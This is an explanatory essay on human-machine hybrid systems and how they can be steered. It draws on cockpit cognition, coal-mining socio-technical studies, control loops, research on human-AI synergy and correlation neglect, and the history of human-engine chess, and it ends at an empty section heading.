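# Human-Machine Hybrid Systems and Whether They Can Be Steered

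## What is a human-machine hybrid, and what does steering one mean?

A human-machine hybrid is a system of people and machines whose results depend on how the two interact. Examples include a doctor reading scans with the help of a diagnostic model, an online encyclopedia that volunteer editors and automated programs (bots) maintain together, and a company that runs most of its business through software. Researchers have studied such systems since about 1950, mainly to make them work better. Steering a hybrid means setting goals for it, seeing where it is heading, and correcting it reliably enough that it meets those goals.

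The cockpit of an airliner descending to land is a hybrid small enough to describe almost completely, as Edwin Hutchins did in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and licensed pilot, had watched crews on more than 100 airline flights, and he chose a small task that nearly every crew performs on every approach. An airliner's wing suits fast flight. At low speed it stops producing enough lift, so the crew enlarges it in stages by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight that day. Below that speed the aircraft comes close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift that is very dangerous near the ground. Extending the flaps early, at high speed, puts heavy air loads on them. The cockpit therefore has to store several speeds for half an hour and supply the right one at the right moment.

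In Hutchins's example, the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet, prepares the landing speeds about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light. The pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight off a display (say, 121,600 pounds) and opens a booklet to the card for 122,000. The card gives 227 knots as the minimum with slats and flaps in, 177 with the slats out, 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and 128 for landing. The pilot posts the card where both can see it, reads the speeds aloud, and moves four small pointers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of the airspeed dial. The other pilot reads the numbers back and sets a second dial the same way. After that, neither pilot has to remember the speeds. As the aircraft slows and the needle nears a bug, the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle.

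Some of the remembering presumably happens in the pilots' heads, but most of it happens in the booklet, the posted card, the spoken numbers and the bugs. Hutchins concluded that "the memory of the cockpit is not made primarily of pilot memory". The bugs let pilots look at whether two things are close together instead of recalling and comparing numbers, without changing the pilots' own memories. Pilots can also catch mistakes this way, because the card shows the weight as well as the speeds and sits a few inches below the weight display.

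Hutchins wrote a deliberately stylised account of a task that almost always goes right, and he never saw a crew fail to set the approach speeds. His account is therefore useful for understanding how the system works, but not for estimating how often it fails. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, credits this approach as an advance over studies of individual pilots but judges that it still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system. Even so, a perfect test of each pilot's memory would not tell an airline whether its cockpits will have the right speeds at the right time. To find that out, the airline has to study the crew and the equipment together. Hollan and Hutchins made this a general rule by defining a cognitive process by how its elements work together, whether or not they are all in one place.

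Philosophers disagree about whether tools of this kind are literally part of a mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be, if its owner relies on it as other people rely on memory. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that connecting an object to a mind does not make it part of that mind. This dispute does not affect steering, because a card for the wrong weight gives the crew the wrong speeds either way.

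### Where the idea came from

The idea that people and equipment form one system and should be designed as one came out of British coal mines. Eric Trist gives a first-hand account in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). In 1949 his employer, the Tavistock Institute in London, was looking for ways of working that would raise industrial output without much new capital. Ken Bamforth, a trainee there and a former miner, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that small groups of men on one seam swapped jobs and shifts among themselves and needed hardly any supervision. Absence was low there and output was high. In the rest of the pit, mechanisation had come with giving each man a single task and having supervisors coordinate the work.

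Trist and Bamforth published their study of that opposite arrangement in 1951. Before mechanisation, small teams had dug coal from short faces and done the whole job themselves. The new "longwall" method spread the men along a much longer face and split the work across three shifts. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, Talking About Organizations' episode page on the article, no team or person could see the entire task any longer. Morale fell and the men blamed one another. Managers could not watch the whole operation either, so new layers of management grew up between them and the miners. Trist concluded that performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the social and technical parts of work fit each other. He used the term "socio-technical system" to mean an organisation or process whose human and technical parts shape each other, so that designing one without the other is likely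 to cause problems.

On this view, people working with the same machinery can be organised in different ways. Trist, Higgin and colleagues tested this in *Alternative Work Organizations* by comparing two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the "conventional" face, 14 groups each did one task and were paid separately. On the "composite" face, the men worked as a single team, rotated through the tasks and shared one pay note equally.

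| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Absence, share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks worked before losing a cut of coal | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

The last row somewhat overstates the composite face's advantage, because the conventional face had worse haulage and the figures are not adjusted for this. The comparison also covers only two faces, which differed in pay as well as in rotation and responsibility, so it cannot show which of these caused the gaps. But the gaps are large, and the cutting equipment does not explain them.

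The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider brought computers into the discussion with *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He had recorded his own working time in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He was the only subject, and he acknowledged that the sample was inadequate. He proposed that a computer do this clerical work, interacting with a person in real time, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

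Licklider distinguished this partnership from tools that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and from systems whose designers had aimed for full automation but did not achieve it. In those systems, which he suggested calling "humanly extended machines", people stay on to do whatever proved infeasible to automate, and they are there "more to help than to be helped". He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate in the distant future. He estimated that the partnership would be useful for 15 years before then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

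Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), widened the unit further. He argued that the thing to improve was a trained human being together with that person's artifacts, language and methods. Someone with an ordinary brain who grew up without cars or telephones cannot drive through traffic because they lack the rest of this system. To see what happens when tools get worse, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and it got larger when he hurried. He then asked what government, commerce and careful argument would have become in a civilisation that never had a handier pen. The brick was more an illustration than an experiment, and he also gave an example of a better tool, an imagined typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. A writer who owned one would start to draft differently, putting down thoughts in any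 order and rearranging them later.

A change to one part of the system spreads to the rest, including the person. Engelbart borrowed the term "intelligence amplifier", which he credited to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, and said that the whole system has the amplified intelligence, while the person's native intelligence stays the same. This complicates steering, because whoever adds a machine to a hybrid also changes how the people in it work, and some of them may be responsible for noticing when the hybrid goes wrong.

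### What counts as a hybrid

The usual term in recent research is "hybrid intelligence". *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence. The results must be better than either could have achieved separately, and both must keep improving by learning from each other. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) similarly requires goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone.

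These are reasonable aims, but they make an awkward definition because they build success into the term. A hospital whose doctors diagnose worse after it adopts a model would not count as a hybrid, even though it most needs correcting. Researchers call it synergy when a combination outperforms both of its parts, and this should be measured case by case. "Hybrid" on its own therefore covers any system of people and machines whose results, good or bad, depend on their interaction. The term also doesn't imply that the parts share the same goals, and Dellermann and colleagues note that the agents' goals are not always aligned.

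The category is very wide, and almost any workplace with a computer falls into it. Trist followed his colleague Fred Emery in keeping "socio-technical" for organisations that depend directly on equipment and materials for what they produce, which leaves out bodies whose main business is values or group interests. A hybrid can be a good deal smaller than an organisation, too. Trist sorted his systems into three levels (the work group, the whole organisation and society at large), and now that one person can work all day with one AI model, it makes sense to add a fourth below them:

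- **Pair.** One person and one machine, such as a radiologist with a diagnostic model.
- **Team or crowd.** Several people and several machines on a common task. The cockpit is a tight example. The online encyclopedia is a loose one, since most of its contributors never meet.
- **Organisation.** A colliery, a hospital, or a delivery company whose software assigns the jobs and sets the prices.
- **Society.** A state that collects taxes and pays benefits through its databases. Trist's own example at this level was the media.

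The smaller systems sit inside the larger ones. The radiologist and the model belong to a department, which is part of a hospital, which is part of a national health system. Good results at one scale do not guarantee good results at the next. At the conventional coal face, a group could do its own task competently and still leave a mess for the next shift. A hospital may likewise have excellent pairs of doctors and models but a waiting list that nobody has under control.

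### Steering and the control loop

A thermostat is about the simplest example of steering. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and if it is below 20, the thermostat switches on the boiler. The boiler warms the air, and the sensor measures again. Engineers call this repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening a control loop, and the goal comes from outside it.

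The thermostat works by repeated small corrections, so it needs no weather forecast or information about open windows. It can still fail at any point in the cycle. If the sensor is mounted above a radiator, the reading looks fine while the room stays cold. If the boiler is too weak for January, the room barely warms even though the reading and the decision are both right. If the radiators take an hour to warm up and another to cool, the temperature overshoots and then swings back and forth. If someone has set the dial to 12 by mistake, even a perfect thermostat will hold the room at 12.

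The cockpit has a loop of this kind, in which people do two of the three jobs. On the final approach, an orange pointer on the airspeed dial marks the target speed. The pilot who is not flying watches the needle and calls out the airspeed whenever it strays more than five knots from the target, and the flying pilot corrects it. The call is spoken because the flying pilot is looking at other things. Hutchins noticed that the base of the pointer is about ten knots wide, so the monitoring pilot only has to see whether the needle is touching it. An engineer who had specified the airspeed indicator for two Boeing jets told him that the specifications did not give that width.

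A hospital ward runs the same cycle with many more people. Suppose the goal is for no patient to get worse unnoticed. Nurses take pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate every few hours, and a program turns the readings into a risk score. If the score passes a threshold, the program sends an alert, a doctor comes and decides on treatment, and staff check the next readings to see whether it worked. Readings come late when the ward is short-staffed, people stop hurrying when a low threshold triggers too many alerts, and the doctor may be busy with someone else. There is usually also a slower, outer loop, in which the ward's managers review the patients who deteriorated without warning and change the threshold, the staffing or the software.

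The ward is harder to steer than the room for two reasons. First, it can go wrong in more ways. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to offset the disturbances it faces. Switching a boiler on and off is enough for the room, but the ward needs many different responses. Second, the ward, unlike the room, contains people who know that someone is measuring them. If managers judge the staff by how fast they answer alerts, some will learn to silence alerts quickly, which improves the figures without helping patients.

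Steering in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't require complete control, but it does require the whole loop of acting, observing the results and adjusting. A health minister who buys the same diagnostic software for every hospital and never looks at what happens next has influenced the hospitals, perhaps a great deal, but has not steered them.

### Three questions about control

When people ask whether humans are "in control" of a hybrid, they may be asking who controls the machine, who controls the whole system, or whose goals the system serves. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

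The two coal faces show that people can control their machines without controlling the whole system. On both faces the miners ran their own equipment and had much the same control over it. But on the conventional face, as Trist and colleagues describe it, none of the 14 groups could put a late cycle right, because the next task always belonged to another group. Only management could, by paying one group to finish another's work or by sending in extra men. On the composite face, the team corrected late cycles itself by moving on to whatever task the cycle needed next.

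Management did not control the conventional face very well either. About a quarter of all working time there went on unplanned extra work that one group had made for another. The men who inherited this work were paid for it, so they did not object and the men who caused it had no reason to stop.

Who can see the system seems to matter as much as who operates it. Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* traces the miners' self-governing groups over the following decades. Their autonomy survived a series of managerial attacks, including changed payment systems and new technology. The miners lost it only when full automation brought surveillance systems that made their work visible. The groups had plausibly kept control of the whole partly because nobody above them could sense what was happening underground, which a control loop must do before it can correct anything.

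The composite team ran its own coal face but did not choose its purpose. The state owned the mines and wanted plentiful cheap coal for the country's reconstruction. Pay tied the men's goals to the state's, since 42% of their possible earnings depended on output. In a cockpit, whose goals the system serves is rarely in question, because the crew, the passengers, the airline and the regulator all want the aircraft to land safely. Even so, control of the whole system is spread out. The pilots fly the aircraft, air traffic control may tell them how fast to fly, and the airline and the federal authorities prescribe nearly every step that Hutchins described.

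In a hospital, all three answers can differ. A radiologist who can overrule the diagnostic model on every scan controls the machine, but the hospital's managers decide which scans go to the model and how many minutes the radiologist gets for each. The resulting system may serve the patients' health, a shorter queue, or an insurer's budget, and knowing that the radiologist can overrule the model is not enough to determine which. Licklider assumed that people would set the goals, but he added "at least in the early years".

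## When do people and AI together outperform either alone?

An AI system can make people better at a task and still do the task better without them. Researchers therefore judge a hybrid by two standards. Augmentation means people do better with AI than without it. Synergy also requires the combination to do better than the AI alone.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compare two tasks from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When classifying photographs of birds, people with the AI's advice were right 90% of the time, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy.

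Augmentation is the natural standard where a person has to decide anyway, for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Where the person could be left out, synergy is the better standard, because without it one of the partners would do better alone. Average accuracy isn't always the right measure, though. A hospital may want a doctor who lowers the average slightly but catches rare and disastrous errors. Synergy also matters for steering, because if people are in a hybrid to correct the machine's mistakes, their corrections should make the results better than the machine's own.

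### What the experiments show on average

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. To measure synergy, they compared the combination with whichever partner did better alone. Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only and had AI agents do nearly all of the reviewing.

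| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation, g (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Results behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy, g (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

The gain of 0.53 is medium-sized by the usual conventions. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But where researchers also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the second is a real replication. Their intervals for synergy overlap, so the lower figure for 2026 is not good evidence that synergy has declined.

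The agents in the 2026 analysis began with 1,759 records and followed citations in both directions until they had 15,495. They selected 2,403 of these for a full reading and kept 420. Each paper had to report a peer-reviewed experiment, in English, that compared people working with generative AI to people working alone. The researchers set these criteria and the main analyses in advance. They checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second agent, built on a different company's model, checked another 30. The second agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These are small checks, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different models may make similar errors.

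A more serious weakness is that few researchers tested the AI alone. The synergy figure therefore rests on under 9% of the results, from 54 experiments that may be unusual in other ways. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the figure shrank to −0.20, still clearly negative. The augmentation figure may be a little high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average poorly predicts the result at any particular hospital or firm. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models tested are probably well behind current ones.

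Combinations did better on both standards when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This makes sense, because a good division gives each partner the parts it does best, and nobody has to decide case by case whose answer to use. The evidence is still thin. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so chance could easily have produced the result for synergy (p = 0.031). Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed a division of labour beforehand, and their average synergy of 0.22 was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

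The type of task seemed to matter too. In 2024, synergy averaged −0.27 for decisions between set options and 0.19 for creating things such as text or images, though the creation figure came from only 34 results and could easily have been zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that generative AI on creation tasks was a promising place to look for synergy. Two years later, the overall average for generative AI is no better, but it includes decisions as well as creation tasks, so it doesn't refute their suggestion.

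The largest difference Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 depended on which partner was stronger. Synergy averaged 0.46 when the people alone outperformed the AI alone, and −0.54 when the AI was stronger. A team's result therefore can't be a simple average of its members' results, because an average never exceeds the better one. In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Testing that idea requires looking at what people do when they disagree with the AI.

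### How a team settles its disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out case by case what synergy requires. They consider a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a scan shows a disease. The person gives an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision. The person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns.

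The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of the seven clinical studies analysed. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists used a real AI tool to diagnose bowel lesions from 504 video clips. The short descriptions are plain-language labels for the patterns.

| Person | AI | Final decision | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
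|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | Shared error stands | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | Shared error fixed | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | Bad override | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | Good switch | 46 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | Bad switch | 21 | 540 |
| right | wrong | right | Good override | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | Shared right answer overturned | 11 | 173 |
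| right | right | right | Shared right answer stands | 947 | 6,464 |

Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final decision follows them. The team's results can then differ from the AI's only where the person overrides it. A good override replaces a wrong AI answer with a right one, and a bad override does the reverse. So the team beats the AI exactly when good overrides outnumber bad ones, a condition that Campagner and colleagues call human correction. By the same reasoning, the team beats the person exactly when good switches to the AI's answer outnumber bad ones, which they call algorithmic correction. The team achieves synergy, meaning it beats both the person and the AI, exactly when both conditions hold.

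If the AI is more accurate than the person, the pair outperforms both as long as the person's overrides correct more AI errors than they introduce. Because the AI is right in most disagreements, the person's switches to the AI's answer must then fix more mistakes than they cause, by an even larger margin.

Real people sometimes abandon an answer on which they and the AI agreed, and the general rule allows for this with one extra term:

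- Team's lead over the AI = (good overrides − bad overrides) + (shared errors fixed − shared right answers overturned)
- Team's lead over the person = (good switches − bad switches) + (shared errors fixed − shared right answers overturned)

On the knee scans, the radiologists with the AI made 46 fewer correct decisions out of 1,548 than the AI alone, since (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46. The AI's advice raised the radiologists' accuracy from 76% to 77%, but the AI alone was right 80% of the time. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists with the AI made 775 more correct decisions out of 10,580 than the AI alone, and 359 more than the endoscopists alone. Together they were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone.

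The theorem is close to bookkeeping and can't predict which hospital will get synergy, but it shows what a hospital should count. The result depends on whether the doctor or the model is right when the doctor overrules the model, and which of them is right when the doctor defers to it. Overall accuracy figures for the doctors and the model don't include this information.

The counts also show why the two groups did so differently. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements. They kept it 91% of the time when they were right and 84% of the time when they were wrong, so whether they overrode the AI had little to do with whether it had made a mistake. The endoscopists kept their own answer 64% of the time when they were right and only 23% of the time when they were wrong. They gave way much more often than the radiologists, and in 540 cases they gave up a right answer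 for a wrong one, which is consistent with automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong). They still beat the AI because the answers they kept were usually right.

### The dominance trap

Only three of the seven studies reached synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians made more bad overrides than good ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can prevent synergy if the people working with it fail to catch its errors. They suspect that people rely too much on a strong AI and so stop correcting it.

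Their own counts fit that explanation poorly. Across the four failed studies, clinicians who were wrong while the AI was right kept their answer 59% to 84% of the time. Clinicians who were right while the AI was wrong switched to its answer in at most about 15% of cases. These clinicians overruled the AI too readily, and in the wrong cases.

This kind of trap can arise from arithmetic alone. Suppose a doctor is right 76% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right about 44% of the time. If the AI improves to 95%, the doctor is right in only about 14% of disagreements, even though the doctor's skill hasn't changed. Overriding the AI would then improve accuracy only if the doctor were more than six times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. The endoscopists' ratio was a little under three, and the radiologists'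 was barely above one.

This may also be a simpler explanation for the split in the 2024 meta-analysis. People who usually keep their own answer, and switch only when the AI's answer convinces them, will tend to do better than either partner alone when they are stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when it is stronger. This can happen even if they are no worse at judging the AI's answers in the second case.

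The four failures may also have occurred because they all used a simulated AI. Both studies with a real tool reached synergy. Perhaps experts can recognise a real model's mistakes from visible signs, such as a blurred image or an odd angle, that simulated mistakes lack. Seven studies are too few to separate the effect of simulating the AI from the effect of its strength.

One of those two real-tool studies is also a good test of the general rule. Seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-ray images. They scored 79% alone, the AI scored 78%, and together they reached 88%. When the orthopaedists and the AI had both been right, the orthopaedists changed 16 answers to wrong ones. When both had been wrong, they corrected only 10, for a net loss of six correct answers. But they made 45 good overrides against 9 bad ones and 38 good switches against 5 bad ones, which more than made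 up for that loss. Because the study used only 12 images, a gain of that size might not hold up in a larger one.

### Why the errors have to differ

If a person and an AI make the same mistakes, checking one against the other adds nothing, however accurate both are. Settling their disagreements can correct only the mistakes that one of them avoided. In the knee study, the radiologist and the AI were both wrong in about 5% of cases, so a team that always chose the better of their two answers would have been right about 95% of the time. In the colorectal study, both were wrong in 13% of cases, so the same method would have been right at most 87% of the time.

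If errors had been independent, the rate of shared mistakes would have been about 5% in the knee study and 6% in the colorectal one. The radiologists' errors were therefore close to independent of their AI's, while the endoscopists and their AI shared about twice as many errors as expected by chance. Yet the endoscopists reached synergy and the radiologists did not. Differing errors make synergy possible, but people still have to take advantage of them. The radiologists could have scored up to 15 points higher than the AI, but they ended up scoring lower.

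*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why people and AI can make different errors. They may have different information, as when a radiologist can talk to the patient but a model has only the scan. Or they may process the same information differently, since people reason from broad knowledge of the world and models from patterns in large datasets. To test the effect of information, Hemmer and colleagues had people estimate house prices with advice from a model trained on tables of data, and also showed the people a photograph of each house. In a second experiment, they varied how much the model's ability to classify images differed from people's. In both experiments, the differences helped the team outperform either partner alone.

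A model that closely imitates a doctor's judgement may score highly in testing but add little when a doctor uses it. Campagner and colleagues recommend training models to approach the problem differently from the people they assist, including when software combines the human and model judgements.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People tend to become more confident when two sources agree, but whether they should depends on how much evidence the sources share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the value of independent evidence with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Considering one flag alone, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%, because healthy people are so much more numerous. If both flag the patient and their evidence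 is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

Now suppose the AI has read the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor. Its flag adds no information, so the true chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flag as an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83.1%. This mistake, called correlation neglect, is treating overlapping evidence as independent and so counting the shared part twice.

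The same group of researchers, mostly at MIT, turned the idea into a model of when AI advice helps. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe the person and the AI as each holding a set of clues. Three quantities matter:

- **Capability (τ).** How much evidence each partner has. Accuracy rises with it.
- **Overlap (λ).** The share of the AI's clues that the person already has, from 0 to 1.
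- **Trust (β).** The weight that the person gives to the AI's evidence. At 1 the person doesn't discount it.

A person who ignores the overlap simply adds the AI's evidence, multiplied by β, to their own. Seeing the AI's advice then improves the person's accuracy only if

τ(AI) > τ(person) × (β + 2λ − 2) / β.

With full trust and an overlap of 0.9, an AI less than 0.8 times as capable as the person makes the person perform worse, because the little it adds does not make up for the double counting. Once the AI is about 1.07 times as capable as the person, it does better alone than the pair does, so synergy occurs only between these two thresholds. With an overlap of 0.5, the AI's advice never does harm, and synergy lasts until the AI is about 1.6 times as capable as the person.

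When the overlap is high, making a weak AI somewhat stronger can lower the team's accuracy, because there is more evidence to double-count. Distrust can also help. At an overlap of 0.9, halving the person's trust lowers the AI's minimum useful capability from 0.8 to 0.6 times the person's, but it also lowers the capability at which a strong AI outperforms the team. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse for seeing the AI's advice, so in this model all of the harm comes from how people use that advice.

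Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered each question and rated their confidence, saw a response from one of two AI models, and answered again. Both AI models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Workers who saw responses from the stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88%. Those who saw responses from the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b, scored 79.5%, a statistical tie with the 78.7% that Llama scored alone.

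Correlation neglect did little harm here. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out the extreme case in which workers ignore overlap completely. The workers' main error was giving the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that weight, the formula implies that advice could do harm only if overlap exceeded 86%.

Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, while the real workers did so in 70%. This raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points, but the team was still slightly less accurate than GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning,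 and with a weak model this evidently helped accuracy more than getting the average level of trust right.

In a 2025 interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring described another case of underuse, in which fact-checkers with AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. They sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring attributed this to fact-checkers overrating their own information and ignoring the AI's.

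So far, the evidence that double counting is the main reason hybrids fall short is weaker than the evidence for people underusing the AI, at least among online workers answering quiz questions. Double counting could still matter a great deal when a doctor and a model examine the same scan and have learned from the same textbooks. Kong and colleagues propose applying their method to radiology, but warn that their estimates may not carry over to medicine.

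### Can people learn when to trust an AI?

A possible objection to most of this evidence is that the experiments gave people no chance to get good at working with the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis to see what participants could have learned. Participants in a typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and were never told whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave this feedback, without which it is hard to learn when to trust the AI.

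Studies with feedback reported somewhat higher synergy, but the difference was tentative. It was much clearer among studies in which the AI also explained its output:

| | Synergy, g (95% interval) | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 148 |

Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turned out to be true. This is plausible because an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and someone who never learns the outcome can't tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one. It might also explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect of explanations, if they helped in some studies and hurt in others.

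These results don't yet show that feedback causes the improvement. None of the 74 studies varied it, so the comparison is between experiments with different tasks, participants and AI systems. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the other known factors added in turn, and the direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 versions, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. Only four studies offered both feedback and explanations, according to the list in their supplement, and the interval for synergy in those four includes zero. An experiment that randomly gave feedback to some people and not others, with the same task and the same AI, would be far more convincing.

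It would also need to run long enough to show what people learn. In three studies, Berger and colleagues could follow participants from one case to the next, and found that people came to side more often with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to go on. That should bring a team closer to the AI's level, but to exceed it, people have to learn which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, which is harder.

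Whether people can learn this at work depends on what they find out afterwards. All 370 results in the 2024 analysis came from laboratory or online experiments, where a researcher knows the right answers and can reveal them immediately. A radiologist who overrules a model may wait months for a biopsy or an operation to show who was right. If the radiologist and the model both clear a patient, there may be no further test, and a shared mistake can go unnoticed for years.

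## What happens to the human contribution as AI gets stronger?

Few fields have as long a record as chess of people working with a machine that kept improving. Since 1998, some people have played in partnership with engines, programs that search through possible moves and score the resulting positions. These players find out by the end of the game whether overruling the engine was right, whereas a radiologist who overrules a model may wait months.

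### Chess from 1998 to today

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played another leading grandmaster, Veselin Topalov, with both men allowed to consult a computer during play. Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the players relied on the computers for tactics, the short forcing sequences in which one oversight can lose a game, and concentrated on plans. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, and he concluded that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation. That is plausible, though a six-game match could have ended level for other reasons.

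In 2005 people evidently added a good deal to chess engines, even though the best engines could beat them. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, beat Michael Adams, one of the world's best grandmasters, by 5.5 to 0.5 that June. The website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that year, open to any mixture of people and computers. By Kasparov's account, Hydra fared badly there against strong players with ordinary laptops.

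Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. They were skilled at running the engines, which meant deciding which positions to search more deeply and which program to trust in each kind of position. Kasparov concluded that a good process matters more than a strong player. One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that the useful human skill was no longer the same as skill at chess.

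The engines kept improving. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top players, played two games against the engine Stockfish with help from an older engine, Rybka, and lost 1.5–0.5. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a freestyle event the same year, teams of people and engines won 53 games and engines alone won 42. We can't tell from either result how much the people added, because Nakamura's engine was out of date and the freestyle totals depend on how many games each side played and on what hardware. A clean test would match a team against its own engine on the same computer.

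In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics objected to Stockfish's settings, but the result showed that an engine could reach the top without learning from human games. The best engines are now rated around 3,600, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is d points weaker can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. For a gap of 700 points that is about 0.0175, or one draw in 29 games. This is only a rough guide, because engines and people are rated in separate pools.

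Humans and engines still work together in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. The player chooses the opening, decides which lines the computer should search overnight, and looks for positions that engines evaluate incorrectly, such as fortresses, where the weaker side is safe even though the engine's evaluation heavily favors the other. But the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. This could be because the human contribution has shrunk almost to nothing, or because everyone's play is now close to perfect. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so in the second case any skill that humans still add would not show up in the results.

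### Forecasting which ventures will succeed

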